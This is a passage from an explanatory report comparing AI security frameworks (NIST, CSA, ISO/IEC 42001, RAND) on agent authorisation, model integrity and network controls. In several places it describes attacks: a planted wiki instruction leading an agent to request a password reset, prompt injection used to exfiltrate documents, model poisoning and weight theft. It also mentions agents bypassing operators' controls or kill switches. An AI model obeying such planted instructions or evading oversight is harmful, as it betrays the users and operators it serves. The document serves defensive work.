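The permissions a program needs are easy to list when it does the same thing every day, but much harder to list for an agent. If an employee asks an agent to find out why last night's payroll export failed, the agent might need to read a log, a configuration file or a database, and it may not know which until it has started. Granting access to all three is probably too much, but granting access only to the log may leave the agent unable to find the cause. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable", but doesn't offer an answer.

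Shared service accounts make agents hard to trace. If several agents open tickets through the same account, the ticket log shows the same name for all of them. After a suspicious password reset, an investigator can't tell from that log which agent requested it or which employee the agent was working for. Revoking the account would also stop every agent that uses it, including those not involved in the reset.

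Delegated authority is harder to handle because an assistant works for many people with different rights, and its own account may have access to documents that some of them can't see. An intern who isn't allowed to open the salary files could then ask the assistant to summarise them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them for someone who lacks them.

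The obvious remedy is to allow an action only if the employee, the agent and the current task all permit it:

P(effective) = P(employee) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

This stops the intern, because P(employee) doesn't include the salary files. It may also stop the planted wiki instruction to request a password reset. The employee and the assistant are both allowed to open tickets, but if the task is only to answer a question, P(task) doesn't include opening them. If the model decides what the task is, text that can manipulate the model may also be able to change P(task). It is safer for an ordinary program to set the limits before the model reads any documents, though such a program can't easily allow for needs that only emerge later.

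Booth and colleagues raise the problem that an agent combining data from several sources can reveal too much, even if access to each document is checked separately. An employee might have permission to read a travel calendar, a list of suppliers and a meeting schedule, but the agent's summary of all three could reveal a secret acquisition. The access rules for the three sources don't determine who may see the summary.

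Permissions can also outlast the task. When an employee leaves, the personnel department usually has their accounts closed, but no such process starts when an agent finishes a two-hour job. Unless its access expires automatically, the agent may keep its database key for months, and anyone who steals the key can use it. Short expiry times reduce this risk, but long tasks then need renewals, and a program has to check whether each renewal is justified.

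### NIST's work on agent identity

The concept paper comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds example systems from commercially available products. It was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation, including those that do office work, analyse security data, or develop and deploy software. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, as well as systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions. The support assistant would probably be within scope because it opens tickets.

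Booth and colleagues want to apply existing identity standards rather than invent new ones. Their candidates include:

| Standard | What it does | Possible use with agents |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Issues tokens that let a program reach particular services | Limiting what an agent can do and for how long |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms a user's identity to an application | Linking an agent's request to a person |
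| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities | Telling one agent from another without shared passwords |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Removing an agent's access when its work ends |
| Next Generation Access Control | Bases decisions on attributes of users and resources | Changing permissions when circumstances change |

They also include the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, which uses OAuth to authorise access. In the example company, these standards could work together like this:

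1. An employee signs in, and OpenID Connect confirms who she is.
2. The assistant proves its own identity with a SPIFFE credential and asks for permission to open one ticket on her behalf.
3. An authorisation server checks both identities. It issues a token that names the employee and the assistant, allows the opening of a ticket and expires after five minutes.
4. The ticket system checks the token, opens the ticket and logs both names.

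This replaces the shared account, limits the assistant to the employee's permissions and ends its access automatically. Basic OAuth doesn't record both names in a token, so the company would need an OAuth extension that does.

The token can't show that the employee wanted the ticket. If she asked for one and a planted instruction changed its contents to a password reset for somebody else's account, every check in the list would still succeed. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent could convey the intent of its actions, and how to tie an action to a person's approval. A confirmation screen that shows the finished ticket would help, but less so for an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour, because people soon approve such requests without reading them.

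NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the work as a "potential" project. There is no example system or practice guide for agencies to follow yet.

Guidance on responding to agent misbehaviour came sooner. In October 2026, NIST and two other federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps that include stopping the behaviour and confirming that it is contained before agents resume work. Both are easier if each agent has its own credentials, which its operator can revoke without stopping the others.

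### Selecting controls from threats

While NIST's overlays remain unfinished, organisations can use two older guides that select controls from the same catalogue. Both rely on ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems.

In MITRE's SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues identify 100 SP 800-53 controls that AI may affect. For each threat, they list the relevant controls under environment, platform, model and data. For "loss of models", which covers destruction and corruption, AC-06 appears under all four. The environment also needs controls on outside access, and the model needs measures such as audit logs and restrictions on who can change it. Kressel and colleagues regard write access as especially important, because an attacker needs it to corrupt a model.

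They also describe the risk that remains after the controls are in place. An insider with legitimate write access could still damage the model, and tampering could go undetected. The framework gives assessors interview questions for each control and system element, which could supplement the interviews in the AC-06 example.

The result depends a good deal on how the authors divide up the threats. Under "model poisoning", SAFE-AI lists only SR-03, a control on supply chain processes. In an illustrative example, Pillitteri and Vassilev name eleven controls for the same risk, including least privilege, integrity checks and input validation. SAFE-AI covers some of the same ground under "loss of models", so the gap is smaller than it looks. But Kressel and colleagues themselves recommend access restrictions and continual testing against poisoning, and a reader who copied only the controls from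 the "model poisoning" row would miss both.

SAFE-AI's 100 controls aren't directly comparable with the 59 in NIST's outline, because SAFE-AI covers AI in general while the outline covers only predictive AI, and because NIST calls its list incomplete.

The Department of Defense (DoD) published version 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* on 14 July 2025. DoD (2025) organises the selection of controls by phase of the system's life, with a pair of tables each for design, development, deployment and use, and monitoring. One table in each pair matches threats to mitigations, and the other lists security priorities. The department drew the threats from ATLAS, interviews with its own experts and internal analysis.

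It takes its controls from CNSSI 1253, the instruction for selecting SP 800-53 controls for US national security systems. Since October 2023 the department has required its organisations to use that instruction for all their systems, not only national security systems.

The guide lets system owners decide which of its listed controls are appropriate and feasible for an AI system, rather than setting a fixed number. They record any departure from their baseline in the security plan, and if a departure leaves a risk unmitigated, they must track that risk until they close it. The guide is advisory, but every system needs a formal assessment and an official's authorisation before it can operate. Because that official can ask why a system owner left a control out, the selection has more force than a voluntary list would have alone.

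## The CSA AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001

When an outside provider hosts a model, the provider and the customer have to agree who is responsible for each part of an SP 800-53 control. The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) includes a proposed division of responsibility. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing, released the matrix in July 2025. It is free and voluntary, and covers AI systems that run in the cloud.

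The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) calls each entry in the matrix a control objective. Each one describes something an organisation should do or achieve, and most leave the method open. Version 1.0 had 243 control objectives in 18 groups, or domains. Version 1.1, from mid-2026, has 247 in the same number of domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026).

The matrix is a large spreadsheet. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) explains that each control objective is classified in five ways: whether it is specific to AI, who is responsible for it, which layer of the technology it concerns, which stage of the system's life it applies to, and which of nine kinds of threat it addresses. A security manager worried about data poisoning during development could filter by that threat and that stage to get a much shorter list.

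CSA publishes several documents with the spreadsheet. The AI-CAIQ is a questionnaire of 320 questions that an organisation can answer about itself or send to a supplier. Implementation guidelines explain how each type of company can carry out the controls, and auditing guidelines give assessors procedures for checking them. CSA also maps the matrix to other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act.

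### From cloud security to model security

CSA built the AI Controls Matrix on its older Cloud Controls Matrix. Bregkou describes the AI matrix as a superset of version 4.1 of the cloud matrix, so a company that already follows the cloud matrix can keep that work and add the AI controls. The AI matrix also shortens the name of the infrastructure domain and adds a Model Security domain.

The other 17 domains therefore come from cloud security, and many of their controls have little to do with AI in particular. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists 21 controls on encryption and keys, 15 on data centres and only 13 on model security. But the older domains also contain AI controls. Identity and access management includes restricting agents, data security includes preventing data poisoning, and logging includes monitoring inputs and outputs. AIS-15, in the application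 domain, covers prompt injection, which no provision of the ETSI standard names.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* incorrectly lists Model Security as new in version 1.1. Catteddu named the domain in July 2025, and the list for version 1.0.3 contains all 13 of its controls. Bregkou herself says that version 1.0 introduced it. She also calls it "entirely new", which is true only in comparison with the cloud matrix and may have caused the error.

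The 13 controls fall roughly into six subjects:

| Subject | Controls | Example of what they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Training pipeline security (MDS-01), artifact scanning (MDS-02) | Scanning model files |
| Documentation | Model documentation (MDS-03), its requirements (MDS-04) and validation (MDS-05) | Comparing the documentation with the current model |
| Resistance to attack | Adversarial attack analysis (MDS-06), hardening (MDS-07) | Reviewing a model's security at least every six months |
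| Integrity | Integrity checks (MDS-08), signing (MDS-09), secure format (MDS-13) | Checking a signature before loading a model |
| Operation | Continuous monitoring (MDS-10), model failure (MDS-11) | Sending an alert when performance changes suddenly |
| Outside models | Open model risk assessment (MDS-12) | Watching for new vulnerabilities in an open model |

The integrity controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* are stricter than ETSI's, which don't require signatures or repeated checks inside a company. MDS-09 calls for a signature check whenever a model changes hands or a server loads it from storage. MDS-08 calls for comparing hashes after any change of hands, and otherwise at least once a year, depending on the risk. If a company kept a model in-house and compared hashes only once a year, an intruder who replaced the file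 soon after a comparison could go unnoticed for months. The signature check would catch the replacement the next time a server loaded the file.

MDS-13 addresses the risk that a model file contains code that runs when someone loads it, which some older formats allow. CSA recommends safer formats, such as SafeTensors, which stores the weights and a description of their layout but no code.

### Five roles and one control

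The implementation guidelines cover five roles. In the original example, the company builds its own support assistant and so has several roles at once. Suppose instead that it buys the assistant from a software vendor. The five roles then belong to five different parties:

| Role | What it does | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | The firm that trained the language model |
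| Orchestrated service provider | Runs a platform that connects and manages models | The platform that sends each question to a model |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying infrastructure | The owner of the servers |
| Application provider | Builds the application that people use | The software vendor |
| AI customer | Uses the service and secures its own use of it | The company |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles, including the cloud service provider and the customer. CSA's launch announcement called the cloud service provider an infrastructure operator and didn't list the customer.

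MDS-11, on model failure, assigns duties to all five parties. It calls for assessing how the model and its serving infrastructure could fail, limiting the damage, and re-evaluating regularly. All five parties should define service-level agreements (contractual promises about performance and reliability) or service-level objectives (internal targets for them).

The model provider has no other duty under MDS-11. It could promise, for example, that a new version will do at least as well as the old one on an agreed set of test questions.

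The cloud service provider would more naturally promise that its servers will be available 99.9% of the time. That is useful, but a model can start giving wrong answers after an update while every server is running normally, so the company also needs the model provider's figure.

**The orchestrated service provider** should keep several models available and track each one's quality, errors and response times. When a model falls below a set threshold, the platform should automatically stop using it and wait before trying it again. If too few healthy models remain, the service should degrade gradually rather than stop.

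CSA also recommends deciding by quorum, where enough of the models have to agree. Suppose three models judge whether a ticket is urgent, and their votes are weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 according to their reliability. The platform accepts a judgement only if the models that agree on it have a combined weight of at least 0.6. The most reliable model then needs the support of one other model, and the other two can't overrule it because their combined weight is only 0.5. A quorum could also limit the damage from a poisoned model, unless all three were built from the same poisoned base model. Quorums work less well for free text, because two correct answers rarely use the same words.

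**The application provider** has the same duties as the platform. The vendor may not need its own backup models if the platform has them, but it has to know whether the platform does. It also has to decide what happens if every model fails. For the support assistant, the simplest fallback would be to pass the employee's question to a person.

**The AI customer** shares the duty to define service levels. In practice, the company would write the levels it needs into its vendor contract and check whether the vendor meets them. It would also be sensible to let employees open tickets by hand when the assistant is down.

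The division of responsibility varies by control. Under MDS-09, the model provider, the platform, the vendor and the cloud provider share responsibility for signatures, but the customer doesn't, presumably because it never handles the model file. MDS-12, which covers the risks of open models, includes the customer but not the model provider. This makes sense for a freely downloaded model, since the firm that released it can't assess how every downloader will use it.

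CSA assigns no shared duties for hardening a model against attack (MDS-07) because it says this requires access to the weights. But the first measure CSA lists is writing suitable system prompts, which a software vendor can do without that access.

Where two parties have the same duty, as the platform and the vendor do for backup models, they still have to agree on who does what. Version 1.0.3 has six controls on this shared responsibility (STA-02 to STA-07), including one on control ownership, but they help only if the parties are in contact. The company in the original example may have no contract with the firm that trained its model, and can't make that firm promise anything. It is also a model provider under CSA's definition, which includes fine-tuned models, so it would have to do much of the work itself.

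### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard like ISO/IEC 27001, but it covers an organisation's work with AI rather than its information security.

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It then assesses the AI risks in those activities, chooses controls to treat them, and compares those controls with the reference controls in the standard's annex. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which gives reasons for including or leaving out each control. It also has to audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

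Separate certification bodies, not ISO, issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Their auditors check whether an organisation's management system meets the standard. The certification bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for auditors' competence in AI and for managing conflicts of interest, according to iTeh Standards' summary, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

A certificate is decent evidence that somebody in the organisation is responsible for AI risks, that the organisation assesses them by a repeatable method, and that it follows up on problems. This matters to buyers because a supplier without such a process would probably be slower to notice and fix a flaw.

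Certification is much weaker evidence about a particular system. The company's certificate could cover its recruitment software but not its support assistant. Even if the certificate covers the assistant, the company might have considered prompt injection, judged the risk acceptable and documented its reasons. An auditor could find this process satisfactory even if nobody had tried to manipulate the assistant. Two certified companies can also have quite different controls, because each chose them based on its own risk assessment.

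The matrix describes controls in more detail than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison from an audit firm, also points out that the standard isn't based on roles, whereas the matrix assigns ownership of controls. An organisation could use the standard to decide how it manages AI risk and the matrix to decide what its engineers should do.

### The levels of STAR for AI

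CSA runs an assurance programme called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), with a public registry where buyers can look up suppliers. In October 2025 it launched a version for AI. The programme now has two levels, and the first has an optional extra check:

| Level | Who does the checking | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The organisation | Its own controls, using the questionnaire |
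| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | CSA's automated tool | The organisation's answers to the questionnaire |
| Level 2 | An independent auditor | The controls in the matrix, alongside an ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 audit |

SOC 2 is an American type of auditor's report on a service company's controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the routes to Level 2.

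To compare the levels, suppose the software vendor claims that it checks a model's signature every time a server loads the model. At Level 1, the vendor writes this in the questionnaire and CSA publishes the answer. No outsider verifies the claim, although the vendor takes some risk if it lies in a public document.

Valid-AI-ted adds an automated review of the answers. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025), CSA first launched the tool for cloud providers, and it uses large language models to score self-assessments and give written feedback. Such a tool can catch vague or incomplete answers, but it can't detect that a well-written answer is false because it has no access to the vendor's servers.

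An auditor can require more from the vendor than a good description. She could look for gaps in the log of signature checks and ask an engineer to try loading an altered model on a test machine, which should reject it. Auditors usually look at samples, so they can still miss things.

Level 2 did not always involve this kind of audit. When it opened in November 2025, an organisation needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score (Cloud Security Alliance, *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, 2025). Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to qualify (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). An independent auditor had examined the management system, but software reviewed the answers about the controls in the matrix.

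In March 2026, CSA published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification*, which sets out how certification bodies must assess the matrix during an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit. An organisation with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can now reach Level 2 without getting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Linford & Co's comparison still describes the earlier rule. A buyer who sees "Level 2" in the registry should therefore check which route the supplier took and when.

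The matrix's own audit controls include A&A-02, which calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, and A&A-03, which calls for further assessments after significant changes or when new risks emerge. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) says the assessors should be independent of the teams that develop and operate the system. That wording seems to allow a company's internal audit department to do the work, so a "yes" to A&A-02 doesn't necessarily mean that an outsider did the assessment.

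### Do such schemes reward paperwork?

Critics of certification schemes complain that organisations can do well in them by producing documents. There is some support for this criticism in the matrix. In version 1.0.3, 27 of the 243 control titles end in "Policy and Procedures" or "Policies and Procedures", and three of the 13 model security controls are about documentation. An organisation can also answer "yes" on the questionnaire for a control with minor gaps if it documents them and gives a plan and a date for closing them.

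Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) says that existing controls aren't written in a way that lets assessors test AI agents in real environments. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) partly agrees, saying in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) that many existing controls are "too abstract to validate".

CSA replies that writing things down is itself useful. To complete the questionnaire, a company has to find out which controls it has, what evidence there is for them, and where its responsibility ends and its customer's begins. Allowing minor gaps encourages companies to report and fix them, because they would have more reason to hide gaps if any gap meant failure. Under the policy controls, an organisation should also apply and evaluate its policies, so an auditor can reject a policy that nobody follows.

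The auditing rules from March 2026 strengthen this reply. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) contains a maturity model, a scale auditors use to score how effectively an organisation manages its controls. A company with an impressive policy and no sign of using it should score badly. The criticism still applies to Level 1, where nobody outside the company has to look at the controls in operation. A high maturity score is evidence of good management, but it does not prove that an attack would fail. Data on whether audited organisations have fewer breaches would help settle the argument.

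### The catastrophic risk annex

CSA plans to provide more testable controls in an annex to the matrix, which will cover catastrophic risks such as humans losing control of an AI system. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that CSA set up for its AI work, runs the project with a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The foundation will identify which existing controls relate to these risks, add new ones where there are gaps, and specify what evidence an auditor should ask for.

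CSA's examples are more concrete than most of the matrix. An assessor might test whether an agent can get around a step that requires human approval, or whether a kill switch works under pressure. The April 2026 timetable has four phases:

- June to September 2026: describe dangerous scenarios and write controls for them.
- October to December 2026: develop methods for testing the controls.
- January to June 2027: try them out in pilot assessments with AI laboratories, cloud providers and other companies.
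- July to December 2027: publish registry entries and a report on the state of these controls.

Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* noted that the announcement contained no specific text for any control. The CSAI Foundation's project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, has a looser schedule, in which writing the controls continues into 2027. The completion date is still December 2027, which would leave less time between finishing the controls and testing them on real systems.

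## RAND's AI Security Guide

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt et al., 2026) is more specific than the ETSI standard or the CSA matrix about what an organisation should do with its networks, machines and buildings. The ETSI standard never mentions multifactor authentication or encryption, and most entries in the CSA matrix don't specify a method. RAND published the guide on 12 February 2026 for developers, security experts and policy professionals, and it covers all types of AI systems. The accompanying tool recommends controls based on the user's answers to questions. Hodgson and colleagues don't intend the guide to replace compliance frameworks, legal advice or expert consultation.

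### The baseline and the four phases

Besides its baseline, RAND's guide has controls for design, development, deployment and operation, which show how to expand or adapt the baseline in each phase. The design phase includes protecting the algorithms, data, computers and staff that a project starts with.

Of the guide's 15 families of control, 11 appear in all four phases. The other four are:

| Control family | Design | Development | Deployment | Operation |
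|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output monitoring and safety checks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure deployment processes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decommissioning and lifecycle documentation | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In RAND's AI Security Guide, operation is the only phase with all 15 control families, so a company that only runs someone else's model can't skip any of them. The guide leaves decommissioning out of the development phase, which is odd because training runs leave behind intermediate copies of the weights that somebody has to delete.

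Much of the baseline is ordinary IT security. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists 36 controls for the design phase, and only seven of them mention models, model training or AI. Most of the others would apply equally well to a payroll system. This is unsurprising, since RAND's *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading* includes NIST's control catalogue and ISO/IEC 27001. Ordinary controls can still protect a model, because a thief may need only an administrator's password to steal its weights. But a company with a decent security programme will already have many of these controls, and those add no new protection for its model.

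RAND says every system "must have" the baseline controls, but this is too strong for some of the controls. Two of them restrict sensitive data according to security clearance levels, which most companies don't have. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a joint government guide, more sensibly says that the right setup depends on the system's complexity, the available resources and the infrastructure.

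### Network segmentation and outbound filtering

Under control A.NSI-1, organisations segment their networks to isolate sensitive infrastructure. On an unsegmented network, any machine can try to connect to any other, so an intruder who gets into one employee's laptop can look for the server that holds the training data and try stolen passwords on it. Segmentation divides the network into zones with firewalls between them, and a strict firewall blocks every connection its rules don't allow.

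The company with the support assistant might use three zones:

| Zone | What it contains | Connections it may open to other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Employees' laptops | The assistant's chat page |
| Assistant | The running model and the search component | Company documents and the ticket system |
| Training | Past support records and fine-tuning jobs | The assistant zone, to deliver finished models |

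The intruder on the laptop can now reach the chat page but not the support records. Breaking into the assistant's server wouldn't get him to the records either, because only the training zone may open connections between those two zones. He would need another flaw or a stolen account that works in the training zone.

Segmentation, like ETSI's separate development environments, doesn't protect anything the assistant has to reach. Firewall rules also tend to loosen over time, for example when an engineer opens a connection to fix an urgent problem and forgets to close it. If one administrator's account works in every zone, an attacker who steals it may be able to reach all of them.

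A thief also has to get the data out, and many firewalls are much stricter about incoming than outgoing traffic. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* for the operation phase call for automated detection and blocking of suspicious traffic in both directions (II.AD-1) and for limits on which internal services, APIs and network resources a language model can reach (II.NSS-2). The strictest limit is an allowlist, a short list of permitted destinations. It would let the assistant's server reach the documents and the ticket system but no address outside the company.

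Limiting how much data a server can send out helps where an allowlist isn't practical. If the fine-tuned model has 70 billion two-byte weights, it takes up 140 gigabytes. At a limit of one gigabyte a day to outside addresses, copying it would take 140 days, which gives somebody a reasonable chance of noticing. The limit wouldn't protect a password, which is only a few bytes long.

Outbound filtering can also limit the damage from prompt injection. If the assistant can open web addresses, an attacker might plant an instruction to send a confidential document to a site the attacker controls. The filter would block the transfer even if the model followed the instruction. It wouldn't help if the attacker could use a permitted destination, such as a ticket that an outside contractor can read.

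### Accounts, training machines and backups

Control CC.ACA-2 requires multifactor authentication for all access to cloud data. A user has to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough. This is hard to apply to all access, because automated programs such as training pipelines can't enter a code from a phone. They normally use secret keys instead, which RAND wants organisations to encrypt and keep in a dedicated key manager (A.CPCC-3). An attacker can also steal a user's code with a fake login page that passes it straight to the real one. Hardware security keys that check the site's address are much harder to trick this way.

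Control CC.TES-1 requires hardened cloud training environments but doesn't list the steps. In practice, hardening means removing unnecessary software, closing unused network ports, replacing default passwords and installing patches quickly. Training machines need this at least as much as other servers because they run a lot of outside code. RAND mentions PyTorch, a software library for training models, and Conda, a package installer, and warns that managing such dependencies poorly can expose a model to attack.

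OWASP's *Development-time threats* has more detail on how to divide up the work. It recommends separate areas for tasks such as data engineering, application development and training, each with its own access rights. An application engineer, for example, may need to read the training data but not change it.

Control COP.DIBS-1 calls for immutable backup storage, especially for logs. The storage system prevents anyone, including an administrator, from altering or deleting a file before a set date. An intruder with an administrator's password therefore can't erase the record of what he did. RAND says this also reduces the risk of data poisoning, though a backup made after the poisoning does not help. Backing up the weights also creates another copy that could be stolen.

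### Physical security

Network controls do little against someone who can walk up to a server and remove its disks. RAND's baseline has three physical controls for organisations with their own machines:

- COP.PIS-1 calls for badge and biometric systems, guards and surveillance.
- COP.PIS-2 calls for cameras and access logs, with records kept for 90 days.
- COP.PIS-3 covers old hardware, which organisations should store securely, track from person to person and eventually destroy.

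The 90-day period is unusually precise for this guide. Assessors can check it, but a company that discovered a theft after four months might have no footage left. The rule on old hardware matters because a discarded disk may still contain training data or model weights.

RAND also expects physical controls to reduce side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from effects such as a machine's power consumption. The company with the assistant can't post guards at its cloud provider's data centre, so it has to rely on the provider's promises and audit reports. RAND has a separate report for frontier laboratories, with five security levels for protecting model weights.

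### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a server running a model has to decrypt the model's weights and the user's question in memory, where an intruder who controls the operating system could read them. Control A.CPCC-1 calls for a secure enclave, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that other software can't read.

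The company could use an enclave on its rented servers like this:

1. It encrypts the fine-tuned weights before uploading them.
2. The server starts an enclave and loads the program that will run the model.
3. The processor computes a hash of that program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Engineers call this attestation.
4. The company's own key server verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
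5. The enclave decrypts the weights and answers questions. The cloud provider's administrators can still switch the server off, but they shouldn't be able to read the weights or the questions.

A large model does most of its computation on graphics processors, so these have to support confidential computing too.

Attestation shows which program is running, but doesn't show whether it has flaws. An enclave doesn't protect against prompt injection or model extraction through queries, because both use the model's normal interface. The company also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the isolation sometimes fails. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to read data from Intel's SGX enclaves. Others have since extracted secrets by inserting hardware between the processor and its memory, so a company using confidential computing still needs guards and locked doors.

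Confidential computing is a demanding requirement for every AI system. It makes sense for valuable model weights on third-party servers, but a small firm running a freely available model would probably gain more from multifactor authentication.

### Ranking controls by threats

RAND lists the controls for each phase in order of how much risk they could reduce, based on a weighted sum of the threats they address. The threats come from OWASP's lists for APIs, language models and machine learning, and from a taxonomy by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). The guide's appendix matches each control to its threats. In its simplest form, the score of a control c is:

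S(c) = Σ w(t) × a(c, t)

Here w(t) is the weight of threat t, and a(c, t) is 1 if control c addresses that threat and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all threats.

The following example uses invented weights and matches, not RAND's. Model theft has a weight of 5, prompt injection 3 and data poisoning 2.

| Control (invented example) | Model theft | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
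| Multifactor authentication | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Encrypting stored weights | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Screening retrieved documents | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Multifactor authentication ranks first and screening last. If the company instead gave prompt injection a weight of 6, screening would rank above encryption, so the source of the weights matters a good deal.

RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) scores attacks as low, moderate or high for both difficulty and consequence. These scores would be a natural basis for weights, since an easy attack with severe consequences deserves more attention than a difficult one that does little harm. But they are based on criteria such as how much skill an attack requires, not on counts of real attacks. Turning them into weights also means deciding whether "high" should count twice or ten times as much as "moderate". In another RAND report, *A Structured Approach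 to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) say that the field still needs clear standards for classifying weaknesses specific to AI.

### Problems with the sum

Combining several threat lists means counting some threats more than once. The *Deploy* part of RAND's appendix matches encryption of model weights (MW.ACA-1) to four threats, three of which overlap heavily: "Model Theft", "Model Stealing Attack" and "Model Extraction". Unless the scoring weights correct for this, a control against model theft gets extra credit because three lists include it.

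The lists also go out of date. RAND's tables number excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, as the eighth threat to language models. OWASP ranked it sixth in 2025 and third in 2026, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. RAND therefore seems to have used an older edition of OWASP's list, and a company deploying agents might want to give that threat more weight.

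Summing over the threats matched to each control also favours controls with broad descriptions. RAND's *Operate* matches monitoring of a model's interface to 19 threats when the model is for internal use (II.SML-1), but matches the identically worded control to only nine when the model is part of an external product (IE.SML-1). It's hard to see why monitoring would address fewer threats in a product open to outsiders. If all threats had equal weight, the control's score for the external product would be less than half its score for internal use.

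Every match counts fully in the simple formula, however weak the protection. In the design phase, RAND matches prompt injection to training employees to recognise social engineering (HT.STAP-1). Such training may stop someone from pasting a suspicious text into the assistant, but it does almost nothing about an instruction hidden in a wiki page. (The baseline gives this control a different number, HT.STAP-2, so an organisation should copy the wording as well as the identifier.)

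The most serious problem is that controls depend on one another. Suppose the company in the invented example can afford two controls, and each stops 80% of the attacks it addresses. The ranking recommends multifactor authentication and encryption, which both address model theft and leave prompt injection untouched. If the two controls fail independently, only 4% of theft attempts succeed, and the remaining weighted risk is:

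(5 × 0.04) + 3 + (2 × 0.2) = 3.6

Replacing encryption with screening gives:

(5 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.2) = 2.0

Following the ranking therefore leaves almost twice as much risk as the alternative, and even more if the two controls tend to fail together. An attacker who takes over an administrator's session after login may get past multifactor authentication and also have access to the encryption key. If every attack that beats one control also beats the other, 20% of thefts succeed and the remaining risk rises to 4.4. IAPS (2024), a policy institute, advised NIST to recommend several measures that fail independently, so that one cause can't defeat them all.

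Other controls are useless on their own. Attestation, for example, protects the weights only if the key server withholds the decryption key until the check succeeds. Simply adding up the controls would count attestation as protection even if the server being checked already had the key.

In the data section of the RAND guide's design phase, continuous monitoring (D.CSM-1) comes first and restricting access by clearance (D.ACA-1) comes fourth, although both list the same three threats. Unless the first four controls are tied, the order must depend on more than the threats listed for each control.

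The ranked lists also omit some of the most useful baseline controls. The list for cloud computing in the design phase ranks confidential computing first and hardened training environments fifth and last. It doesn't include multifactor authentication, so a company can't use it to decide whether to buy that or confidential computing first.

RAND calls its order a starting point and warns that each organisation's risks may differ. A company could improve on that order by choosing one control, estimating how much of each threat remains, and recalculating the scores before choosing the next. In the invented example, multifactor authentication reduces the weight of model theft from 5 to 1. Screening then scores 3 and encryption 1, so the company would choose screening next.

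## SANS, OWASP and CoSAI guidance for practitioners

RAND's controls mostly protect the machines and networks around a model. Guides from SANS, OWASP and CoSAI go into more detail about the text that enters a model and what the model can do with it.

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published its first AI security guidelines in March 2025 and version 1.1 in April (SANS Institute, *SANS AI Critical Security Guidelines*, 2025). Version 1.3 followed in December. The guidelines are voluntary and are under 20 pages long. Many of the contributors work for security vendors or large companies such as SAP and Verizon.

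### From six categories to eight

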